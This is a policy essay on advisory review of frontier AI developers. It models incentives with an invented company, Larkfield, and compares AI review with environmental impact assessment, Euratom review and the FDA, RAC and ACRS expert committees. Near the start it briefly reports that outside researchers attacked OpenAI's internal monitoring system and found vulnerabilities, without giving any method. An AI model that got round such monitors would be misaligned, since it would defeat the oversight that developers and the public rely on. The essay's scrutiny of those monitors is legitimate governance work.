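OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this weakens its conclusions.

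Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and will not check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Balesni recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. OpenAI presents the four agreements as a first phase that carries out the White House Accord, so it may widen them later.

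Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to a broader test, though it and METR have not yet settled what the test will cover. This is one encouraging sign, because a company that wanted only flattering reports would probably not have invited METR back.

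### When does following advice pay?

A simple model helps to explain why developers fix small flaws readily and why a long delay is harder to accept. Suppose a developer cares only about money. It follows advice when

C < (p × L) + E

C is the cost of following the advice. Following it reduces the probability of a serious incident by p, and an incident would cost the developer L, so the developer can expect to avoid a loss of p × L. E is the penalty the developer expects for ignoring the advice.

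In an invented example, reviewers advise Larkfield to delay a launch by 30 days, at a cost of $300 million. The delay would cut the risk of an incident by 2 percentage points. An incident would cost Larkfield $5 billion and society $50 billion, including Larkfield's loss.

Society avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion, and Larkfield avoids 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million. As in the earlier example of a trillion-dollar disaster, the delay is worthwhile for society but leaves Larkfield $200 million worse off.

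Larkfield will therefore wait only if E is more than $200 million. It would have accepted the same reduction in risk without any penalty if the cost had been less than $100 million. If the cost had been more than $1 billion, society would have been better off without the reduction as well. Purely advisory review is likely to fail when the cost falls between those two figures.

Most of the documented fixes were probably easy enough that the developer would have wanted to make them anyway. OpenAI did accept a delay to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but the request came from a government that had just forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI may have expected severe consequences if it refused.

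The developer also makes its own estimate of p. If Larkfield's engineers think the delay would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the delay is worth $25 million to them, and E must exceed $275 million. They might be right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. A developer that rejects advice may be protecting its profits, but it may also have found a weakness in the reviewers' evidence.

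### Raising the cost of refusal

Publication raises E if customers, investors or employees react to what they read. Suppose Larkfield earns $10 billion a year from customers after costs. A published warning that reduced those earnings by 2% for one year would supply the missing $200 million. If redactions leave only a one in four chance that customers learn about the warning, their reaction would have to reduce earnings by 8% to produce the same expected loss.

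It isn't clear that people react this strongly. METR announced in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that year the company was preparing what Scripps News called potentially the biggest stock market debut ever. But this is a weak test, because METR had also said the risk was very low. A public finding that a model was too dangerous to release might have frightened investors much more.

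A duty to reply adds little work, perhaps a few weeks of staff time. It helps mainly by making publication more effective, since a developer has to give reasons that its critics and its own engineers can check. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI answered 17 recommendations without much trouble, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted fewer of them if it hadn't had to answer.

Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm to other people. Suppose the advice would cut Larkfield's risk of an incident from 5% to 3%. If Larkfield had to pay compensation after any incident, the extra bill would have to exceed $10 billion to make the advice worth following, because 2% of $10 billion is the missing $200 million. If courts made it pay only when it had ignored a warning, refusing would carry a 5% chance of paying, and the bill would only have to exceed $4 billion. Courts haven't settled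 how much weight an AI evaluator's warning should carry, so a developer can only guess at these amounts. Its lawyers may also want reviewers to put fewer warnings in writing.

Insurers could charge less to developers that follow advice. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of the harm that Larkfield might do to others. Cutting the risk by 2 percentage points saves the insurer an expected $20 million, so a fair discount would close only a tenth of the gap. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to follow advice. If a policy covers $2 billion of Larkfield's own $5 billion loss and costs the same whether or not it follows advice, the delay is worth $60 million to the company rather than $100 million. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to answer insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers still waiting for those answers are unlikely to have good data on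 which advice prevents losses.

Governments could also refuse to buy from developers that ignore serious findings. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into public contracts, with the strictest ones for fields such as defence and health. If Larkfield sells the government $400 million of services a year and keeps a quarter of that as profit, losing one year's contracts would cost it $100 million, half of what is needed. A ban might also influence other customers. The threat is less credible when an agency depends on the model, because officials would have to give it up. There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a frontier model to satisfy such a purchasing rule.

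These penalties can add up, but when submission is voluntary they can also discourage companies from agreeing to a review. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is an even chance that reviewers will recommend the 30-day delay, and E is large enough to make it comply. Complying would leave it $200 million worse off, so agreeing to a review costs it $100 million on average. A company that considered only money would decline the review, or would agree to one too narrow to produce that advice.

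## What do environmental and nuclear project reviews show?

Unlike a voluntary AI review, an environmental impact assessment is usually compulsory for a company that wants to build a motorway or a dam. The assessment examines what the project would do to its surroundings. Officials must consider the findings before they decide whether to allow the project, but they don't have to follow them. The United States has required such assessments since 1970 and the European Union since the 1980s, so there is long experience of delays, lawsuits and attempts to stay below the thresholds for assessment. The EU also has a less familiar procedure for nuclear investment, which is closer to advisory review of AI.

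### The American process

The trigger in U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), known as NEPA, is a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The duty falls on federal agencies, but it reaches private projects that need a federal permit, federal land or federal money. No number defines "significantly", so the agency has to judge which of three levels of review applies:

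- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally does little harm, and the agency writes no assessment.
- An environmental assessment is a short document for cases where the effects aren't significant or the agency doesn't yet know.
- An environmental impact statement is a full study of a project with significant effects.

About 99% of reviews take one of the two shorter forms, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

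For a full statement, the agency publishes a notice and asks the public for comments. It consults other agencies with relevant expertise, then describes the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and the alternatives, including not building it. Since 2023, the company behind the project has been allowed to write the statement itself under the agency's supervision, much as Larkfield writes its own safety case. The agency must still evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for it. The agency then approves, changes or refuses the project.

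Government-wide regulations used to add a requirement close to comply-or-explain. An agency had to publish a draft, respond to serious opposing views in the final version, and wait at least 30 days before deciding. The Council rescinded those regulations in 2025 and confirmed this in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a decentralised system in which each agency's own procedures are the main rules.

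### What the courts require

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service's impact statement compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers. It predicted more smoke from wood stoves in the valley and a loss of winter habitat for mule deer. The Service chose to allow a resort anyway. Four organisations sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Service had to work out how to reduce the damage before it issued a permit.

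In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. NEPA requires an agency to take a "hard look" at the consequences and publish what it finds, but the agency may then decide that other benefits matter more, even if that decision is unwise. The Court said the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing every deer in the herd.

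The Court nevertheless thought these procedures were "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide. Officials learn about the harm before they have committed resources, and publication gives other people a chance to respond. In the ski resort case, the county government learned from the statement that it would need to control smoke. The county later signed an agreement with the Forest Service and other agencies to take certain measures, although the appeals court had found those measures too vague to rely on. Local opposition continued for many more years, and the resort was never built.

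In the same case, the Supreme Court upheld a change in how agencies must handle uncertainty. An earlier regulation had required a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing. In 1986 the Council replaced it with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. An agency must still describe an unlikely disaster if there is evidence for one. This rule would be awkward to apply to AI, because there is no accepted method for evaluating some of the worst outcomes that people fear.

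In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom over what to study in environmental reviews. The case concerned a planned railway, about 88 miles long, to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal railway regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but it had not examined in detail the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court threw out parts of the statement and the approval. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the majority told courts to accept an agency's choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency needn't study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them.

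A law on AI review would raise the same question of scope. Larkfield could say that its training run is one project and that customers' later use of the model is another. Reviewers who accepted this would study theft and containment during the run but ignore most of the model's risks. The law should therefore specify which later uses the first review must consider.

### Size thresholds in the EU

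Annex I of the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive lists projects that always need an assessment, many of them defined by numerical size thresholds, whereas NEPA relies on judgement.

| Type of project | Size at which an assessment is always required |
|---|---|
| Power station burning fuel | Heat output of at least 300 megawatts |
| Airport | Basic runway of at least 2,100 metres |
| Dam or reservoir | More than 10 million cubic metres of additional stored water |
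| Pig farm | More than 3,000 places for production pigs over 30 kg |
| Overhead power line | At least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 km long |

Nuclear power stations are on the list whatever their size. Annex II covers smaller or usually less harmful projects, such as wind farms. National governments decide whether these need an assessment, either case by case or by setting thresholds. They must consider a project's size, its location and its combined effect with other projects.

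The developer writes a report, and the authority consults the public and other public bodies before it reaches a reasoned conclusion about the project's significant effects. The authority must take the results into account when it decides whether to give consent. If it grants consent, the decision must include that conclusion and any environmental conditions. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons. The Directive doesn't require the authority to refuse a harmful project, but other laws may, such as the EU's rules on protected habitats.

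A similar two-annex system could address the main weakness of compute thresholds. Reviewers could examine every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but smaller runs only if a quick check found something unusual, such as large amounts of biological data. The check would take far less staff time than a full review, though someone would still have to tell the authority about the smaller runs.

### Nuclear investment under the Euratom Treaty

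The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a European community for nuclear energy. Article 41 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires companies in listed nuclear industries, including uranium mining, fuel production and nuclear reactors, to notify the European Commission of investment projects that meet criteria for type and size. These projects can be new installations, replacements or conversions. The Council of the European Union set the criteria in *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 2587/1999* (1999), which covers projects that maintain production capacity as well as those that create it.

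Article 42 requires a company to notify the Commission at least three months before it signs its first contracts with suppliers, or before work starts if it does the work itself. Under Article 43, the Commission discusses the project with the company and sends its views to the national government concerned. The European Union's procedural rules (2000), as amended in 2003, call for the Commission to put those views in a recommendation. Under Article 44 of the European Union's treaty text, the Commission can publish the project only if the government and the company agree.

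A recommendation isn't binding, so a company that has given proper notice may build even if the Commission advises against it. But the company also needs a licence from the national nuclear regulator, which can read the Commission's advice and may have its own expert safety committee. The Treaty therefore adds an advisory review to a licensing system, whereas Larkfield's invented Review Office would operate without one.

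In July 2008, for example, the Commission gave its opinion on the owner's plan to finish two reactors at Mochovce in Slovakia, where construction had begun in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. The Commission noted that the reactors lacked the full containment structure used in newer European designs. It recommended that the owner plan for a deliberate crash by a small aircraft and add whatever features the plant needed to withstand one. Slovakia's nuclear regulator approved changes to the plant's design the following month, and the first of the two reactors began supplying power in 2023.

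The owner thus had more than 14 years between receiving the advice and producing electricity. It's difficult to say how much difference the Commission made, because the regulator could have demanded protection against aircraft without the Commission's advice. Limits on publication also make the wider record hard to judge, and there is no good public count of how often companies reject the Commission's advice. A company that does so risks little public criticism if nobody outside government hears about it.

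The European Commission's influence is easier to see where it has binding power over the same industry. When it proposed changes to the notification rules in 2003, it noted that public money for nuclear projects would still be subject to ordinary competition law. It used that law in 2014 on Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear plant. Before approving the government's support, it secured a higher fee for the government's loan guarantee and a larger public share of any unexpectedly high profits. The UK had a strong reason to agree, because it could not lawfully have paid the support without the Commission's approval. But the dispute was about subsidies, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission could have won safety improvements in the same way.

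### Does assessment change projects?

There is little firm evidence on how much assessment improves projects, because nobody can observe what a developer would have built without it. Comparing the original application with the approved project can overestimate or underestimate the effect of review. Suppose 40 of 100 projects change during review, but 15 of those would have changed anyway. Suppose the developers of another 20 had improved their plans before applying because they knew a review was coming. A researcher who compared the documents would credit the review with changing 40 projects, when it changed 45. The two errors nearly cancel out here, but with other numbers the estimate could be far too high or too low.

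Officials do attach conditions to some projects they approve. In the Utah case, the railway regulator approved the line subject to measures meant to reduce environmental damage. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, criticises the Supreme Court for ignoring benefits like these. He mentions harm that agencies avoided because a review revealed it, and destructive projects that courts stopped after finding serious violations. He gives no count of either, so his defence of NEPA is as hard to quantify as the Court's criticism of it.

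Agencies at least seem to give the deepest reviews to the right projects. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, studied a large collection of NEPA documents and found that solar projects with higher generating capacity were more likely to get closer scrutiny. The finding doesn't show whether the extra scrutiny improved the solar farms. Assessment probably has most effect on details such as a road's route or the season for construction, since those are easy to change on paper. That would fit the pattern among AI developers, who readily fix small flaws but have rarely accepted long delays on advice alone.

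### How long reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality measured the time from the first notice to the final document for 1,903 environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2024. These are its figures for recent periods.

| | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in years | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Share finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% |

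In 2024 alone the median was 2.2 years. Fifteen statements in the sample took between 13 and 14 years. These figures include periods when work had stopped, such as when the company changed its plans or lost its funding. The shorter environmental assessments are much faster. Those that the Department of Transportation both started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, although this average leaves out any slow ones that were still unfinished.

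In 2023 Congress set a deadline of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. An agency can extend the deadline for as long as it needs after consulting the applicant. If it misses the deadline without extending it, the company can ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days. Under a 2025 amendment, a company can halve these deadlines by paying 125% of the review's expected cost. The project still can't start if the agency misses its deadline, whereas under OpenAI's 2026 plan a developer could release its model if the government's testers were late. The median time for an impact statement had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, so the new deadlines can't explain most of the improvement.

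The same law limits an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and an environmental assessment to 75. The median statement was 490 pages long in 2016, according to the R Street Institute (2021). For energy projects, the Clean Air Task Force links the new limits to a modest reduction in length. However, agencies can move material into appendices, which don't count toward the limits. A page limit on an AI safety case could fail in the same way if developers moved important test results into a long annex.

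The White House has since tried to avoid many reviews. Its *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) says agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025, and cites an executive order that speeds up federal permits for data centres. Environmental review can affect where and when companies train AI models, but it examines things like a data centre's land and water use, not what the models can do.

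### Delay, lawsuits and their critics

In the Utah railway case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that NEPA had slowed or blocked many projects and made others more expensive. Glicksman objects that the Court offered no empirical support. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Some of the waiting happens after the assessment is finished. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* reports an analysis of federal gas pipeline approvals, which found that the time between the environmental document and the approval order fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 under President Trump, up to December 2025.

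Lawsuits are a better-documented problem. Among 355 large American transport and energy projects that completed federal environmental studies between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued before construction over 28% of those that needed an impact statement. Nearly nine in ten of these cases included a NEPA claim. Opponents sued over almost two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines, so the law has often delayed projects that would help the environment. Even a weak case can be costly if a company's investors are waiting for the result.

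An agency that expects a lawsuit may study every conceivable effect so that a judge can't find a gap. The R Street Institute found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as others. This correlation may be because the Forest Service handles more controversial projects. But if longer documents do protect agencies in court, page limits and lawsuits push officials in opposite directions.

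On the other hand, the risk of a lawsuit gives an agency a reason to take the assessment seriously. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, explains that courts have usually cancelled decisions that agencies made without a required review. In the Utah case, the Supreme Court said that a flawed impact statement doesn't necessarily require cancelling the approval. The ruling should reduce delay, but it also weakens the main penalty for a careless study.

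An AI law could let courts enforce a short list of duties. A judge can easily decide whether Larkfield notified the Review Office, waited 60 days and published a reply to each recommendation. Deciding whether the reviewers had thought deeply enough about a new training method would be much harder, and a right to sue over that could turn a 60-day review into a years-long dispute.

### Splitting projects

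A developer can sometimes avoid a review by dividing one large project into several small ones. Glicksman notes that American agencies have a history of doing this so that no single part seems significant. Courts have often rejected this, but he expects more attempts now that judges must defer to any reasonable boundary an agency sets for a project. The majority opinion requiring that deference did leave room for reviewing closely connected projects together, such as a ski resort and homes built next to it at the same time.

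Numerical thresholds make it more tempting to split projects, because developers know which number to stay below. Ireland used to exempt peat extraction below a set area, and no peat project underwent an assessment even though machines were stripping valuable bogs. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by ignoring the combined effect of neighbouring sites. In 2004 Spain argued before the same court that a 13 km stretch of railway was too short to need an assessment. The court rejected the argument because the stretch was part of a much longer line.

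A developer may also shrink a project to stay under a threshold. Solar companies in England often proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts when anything above 50 needed consent from a national minister. This is not dishonest, and a smaller project may do less harm, but it makes the threshold less useful. Companies do similar things near the thresholds for merger review.

Larkfield could split its run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by using 8 × 10²⁵ in spring, then continuing from the saved model with 4 × 10²⁵ in autumn. Neither stage alone would cross the American threshold of 10²⁶. The remedy is to count all the computation behind the final model and require notice as soon as the company plans to continue past the threshold. Linking training stages is easier than deciding whether two stretches of railway belong together, because a developer's records show which saved model each run started from. The rule helps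 less when Larkfield trains several separate models that are dangerous only in combination.

### What carries over to AI

The Euratom rule on timing is worth copying. Developers may not know that a run will cross a compute threshold until a few weeks before it starts, but they have to arrange chips and electricity much earlier. If notice were due three months before Larkfield signed its main contract for computing power, reviewers would have time to assess physical security and hire specialists. They would learn little about the model's likely abilities at that stage, so Larkfield would have to send a second file once it had a training plan.

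Agencies can also avoid repeating work through a programmatic review, which covers a whole group of projects. Later "tiered" reviews cover only what is new about each project. The Clean Air Task Force found that the median tiered environmental assessment took less time than a full impact statement. That comparison overstates the time tiering saves, because full statements cover projects that are more harmful, but tiered impact statements were also faster than ordinary ones. Only 161 of the 1,326 assessments and statements for low-carbon technologies, about 12%, were programmatic or tiered. A yearly review of Larkfield's security and monitoring, with a short check before each large run, would suit a company that trains new models every few months.

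Speed is the largest obstacle to borrowing more from these reviews. The median environmental impact statement of 2024 took about 800 days. Larkfield's training run takes 69, so the company could complete 11 such runs in a row before the review ended. Opponents of a dam can see the site and ask a judge to stop the work before the valley floods, but outsiders can't tell what model a training run will produce, and the run may finish before a court reads the first filing.

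Environmental reviewers also have more established science to draw on, though they still disagree. The Forest Service's study estimated that development around the ski resort might reduce the valley's deer population by 15%, while state wildlife officials feared a loss of 50%. Both were estimating the same thing, whereas AI reviewers may disagree about whether a test measures the dangerous ability at all.

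The most important difference between environmental assessment and purely advisory AI review is who makes the decision. Environmental assessment is called advisory because its findings don't bind the public authority that receives them. But the builder still needs that authority's consent, and the authority may respond to an unfavorable assessment by imposing costly conditions or refusing. In AI review of this kind, the developer would both receive the findings and make the decision. We therefore can't infer from the record of environmental assessment how often a private company would follow a reviewer's advice when no one else could refuse it permission.

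## What do expert committees in medicine, biology and nuclear safety show?

Environmental assessments seldom end in a plain yes or no, so it is hard to count how often officials follow them. Expert committees sometimes vote, and researchers can then compare the vote with the authority's decision. This section uses three American examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults advisory committees about medicines. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, on genetic engineering from 1974 to 2019. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

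| | FDA committees | RAC | ACRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The FDA asks for advice, often on a new drug | Certain genetic experiments, such as large cultures and, later, gene therapy trials | An application to build or run a power reactor |
| Members | Outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, with patient and consumer representatives | Scientists and some non-scientists, 25 in all by the 1990s | Up to 15 specialists |
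| Form of advice | Discussion and usually a vote, in public | Recommendations, mostly from public meetings | Public letter |
| Recipient | FDA | NIH | NRC |
| How often followed | 78% to 88% of votes in two large studies | No reliable count | No reliable count |

### Votes on medicines

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA can usually choose whether to consult a committee first, but for a drug with a new active ingredient it must either consult one or explain why it didn't. Committee members read the company's evidence and the FDA staff's analysis, hear from the public, and then usually vote.

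*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared the votes at 376 committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The agency departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) gives enough detail to sort the disagreements by subject.

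| Subject of the vote | Votes | FDA stricter than the committee | FDA more lenient | Share in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 271 | 48 | 8 | 21% |
| New use of an approved product | 78 | 13 | 1 | 18% |
| Safety action, such as a warning or withdrawal | 27 | 1 | 12 | 48% |

The FDA was usually more cautious than its committees when they disagreed about a new product or a new use, but less cautious when they disagreed about a safety action. In 12 of the 27 safety cases, the committee wanted a restriction that the FDA hadn't imposed a year later. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because restricting a product that patients already use is more disruptive than delaying a new one. The FDA was also more likely to depart from a committee's advice when its members were divided.

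*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 drug committee votes, or 88%, from 2010 to 2021. Part of the gap between the two studies comes from when the researchers stopped counting approvals. The FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products in the table that it had held back despite a favourable vote. Counting those as agreement lowers the earlier study's disagreement rate from 22% to about 14%.

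The FDA's agreement with negative votes, by contrast, falls over time. A year after a committee had voted against a new drug, the FDA was still withholding approval in 88% of cases. By November 2022 it had approved a third of these drugs, typically about two years after the vote. Some companies may have produced better evidence by then, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers to look at the new evidence.

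Agreement also isn't proof of influence. In the 207 new-drug votes that Daval and colleagues followed to the end of their study, the committees favoured 71% of the drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time:

(0.71 × 0.78) + (0.29 × 0.22) ≈ 0.62

The actual figure was 88%, a much closer match than chance would produce. However, the advisers and the FDA looked at the same trials, and the FDA may often have already made up its mind. Daval and colleagues add that the agency might sometimes organise a meeting in a way that favours the answer it wants.

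### The aducanumab approval

The best-known disagreement concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Biogen later announced that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

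The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, which its neuroscience director explained in a memo to the committee's chairman, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). The agency used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect sign of benefit when a disease is serious and the company will do further studies. Here the sign was that aducanumab cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain.

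The committee had voted on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease. Five members said yes and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. But Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) point out in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* that nobody asked the members whether clearing plaque was an acceptable substitute for evidence that patients got better.

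Dunn's memo is fairly clear and resembles a reply under a comply-or-explain rule. It didn't satisfy the committee, and three members had resigned by September. Congressional investigators later described the approval process as "rife with irregularities". They criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen and for dismissing an unfavourable review by its own statisticians.

The committee's advice may still have influenced others. Several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen's follow-up study had enrolled 29 people when it closed, and the company gave up the drug in 2024. The hospitals and Medicare had their own doubts about the evidence, so the vote can't fully explain their decisions. But anyone deciding whether to buy the drug could read the experts' objections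 in detail. A published AI review could help customers in the same way if they have another model to choose.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA consults its committees less often than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. There were seven in 2025, and the FDA went against the committee after three of them (43%), according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies put the disagreement rate at 16% for 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since one different decision would change the rate by 14 percentage points.

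Drug meetings then stopped for about nine months. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* (2026) quotes a senior FDA official complaining that the meetings were slow and costly and that some members hadn't done the reading. When the meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, a committee voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. Members doubted that the trial justified switching patients to the drug before their cancer had visibly progressed. The FDA still approved it in September. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* reports that the drug cut the risk of progression or death by 56% but that data on overall survival were still immature, so reasonable experts could disagree.

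The agency hasn't abandoned the committees. On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new scientific members and consumer representatives.

### Ten litres of culture

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee asked researchers to postpone certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory body. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October, according to a National Academies timeline. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the RAC turned the scientists' principles into guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

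Talbot, an NIH official, explained in 1983 that the guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment meant measures such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment meant using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The 1976 guidelines also set a scale threshold. Researchers were not to grow more than 10 litres of culture if the added DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC approved an exception. NIH reasoned that a larger culture was more likely to escape. In 1978 it extended the rule to all large cultures except those whose DNA researchers had studied thoroughly and found free of harmful sequences.

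Culture volume has the same strengths and weaknesses as training compute. A researcher knows it in advance and an inspector can check it easily, but a litre of a deadly microbe is far more dangerous than a tank of harmless yeast. NIH dealt with this by combining volume with what was known about the DNA.

Splitting work to avoid review is less of a problem for cultures than for training runs. If the rule counted each vessel separately, a laboratory could avoid review by growing three 8-litre cultures instead of one 24-litre culture, but a single leak would release only a third as much. A developer that splits a training run still ends up with the same model.

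The 10-litre threshold soon affected industry, because companies that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria needed much larger tanks. As NIH and the RAC gained experience, they left most of this review to biosafety committees at each institution. The RAC was still discussing the rules for large cultures in October 1990, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990). The guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) kept the threshold, but by then it mainly determined which containment measures applied, with less strict measures for organisms known to be safe. A compute threshold could change in the same way, from a trigger for national review to a trigger for standard precautions.

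NIH's guidelines had force because NIH paid for the research, although it is not a regulator and the guidelines weren't law. An institution that ignored them could lose its grants, which few universities could afford. NIH later required the institutions it funded to apply the guidelines to all their recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approvals, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. The US government has less of this power over the largest AI developers, which get most of their money from customers and investors.

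### A duty to review reactors

The ACRS owes its legal position to a case in which officials ignored its advice. In 1956, when the committee had no statutory basis, it told the Atomic Energy Commission that there wasn't enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's report from the public. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law, required it to review reactor applications and made its reports public. The Detroit reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't show that the committee was right about the design.

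According to the NRC, the law requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The committee does this in letters to the Commission. A typical letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), begins with numbered conclusions and recommendations. According to the letter, members had also met NRC staff in closed sessions over the previous six months, so some of the discussion behind the advice was not public.

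Such a review contributed to a design change in a small reactor from the American company NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. In some accidents, water would boil off and condense elsewhere without its boron. In 2020 the committee warned that this diluted water could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale added holes to a wall inside the reactor so that the water would mix better. In July 2020 the committee supported the design but wanted more work on how operators would recover from such an accident. The NRC certified the design in 2023. NRC staff and NuScale's engineers also worked on the problem, so the committee was only partly responsible for the improvement.

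The committee is now losing some of its work. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum required by law. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the resulting rule, which the NRC published on 17 November 2026. The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

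Under the rule, the NRC no longer has to send applications for reactor licence renewal to the committee. The committee also loses its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC considers subjects such as physical security and off-site emergency response beyond the scope of the committee's reviews. A similar limit would badly weaken an AI review, because theft of the model is one of the main risks.

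The case for the change is reasonable. Rep. Harshbarger's office argues in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* that Congress created the committee when the government had little expertise of its own, and that the NRC now has plenty. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also spoke well of the rule. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year, so the main argument is faster licensing. The risk is that nobody outside the agency will look at a routine application that turns out to have an unusual problem.

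### Advising a regulator or a developer

Each of the three committees advised a public authority that could refuse something the applicant wanted. The FDA can withhold approval, NIH could withhold funding, and the NRC can withhold a licence. NuScale had a strong reason to deal with the boron problem, because publishing a reply would not have been enough to get its certificate. The Commission's opinions on nuclear investment under the Euratom Treaty also go to a government whose regulator can refuse a licence. Advice on AI often goes only to the developer.

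In an invented case, reviewers advise a company called Larkfield to delay a launch by 30 days. The delay would cost Larkfield $300 million and avoid an expected loss to society of $1 billion, of which only $100 million would fall on the company. Larkfield will refuse if it considers only its own finances. But if the same advice went to a regulator with power over the launch, the regulator could compare $300 million with $1 billion and order the delay.

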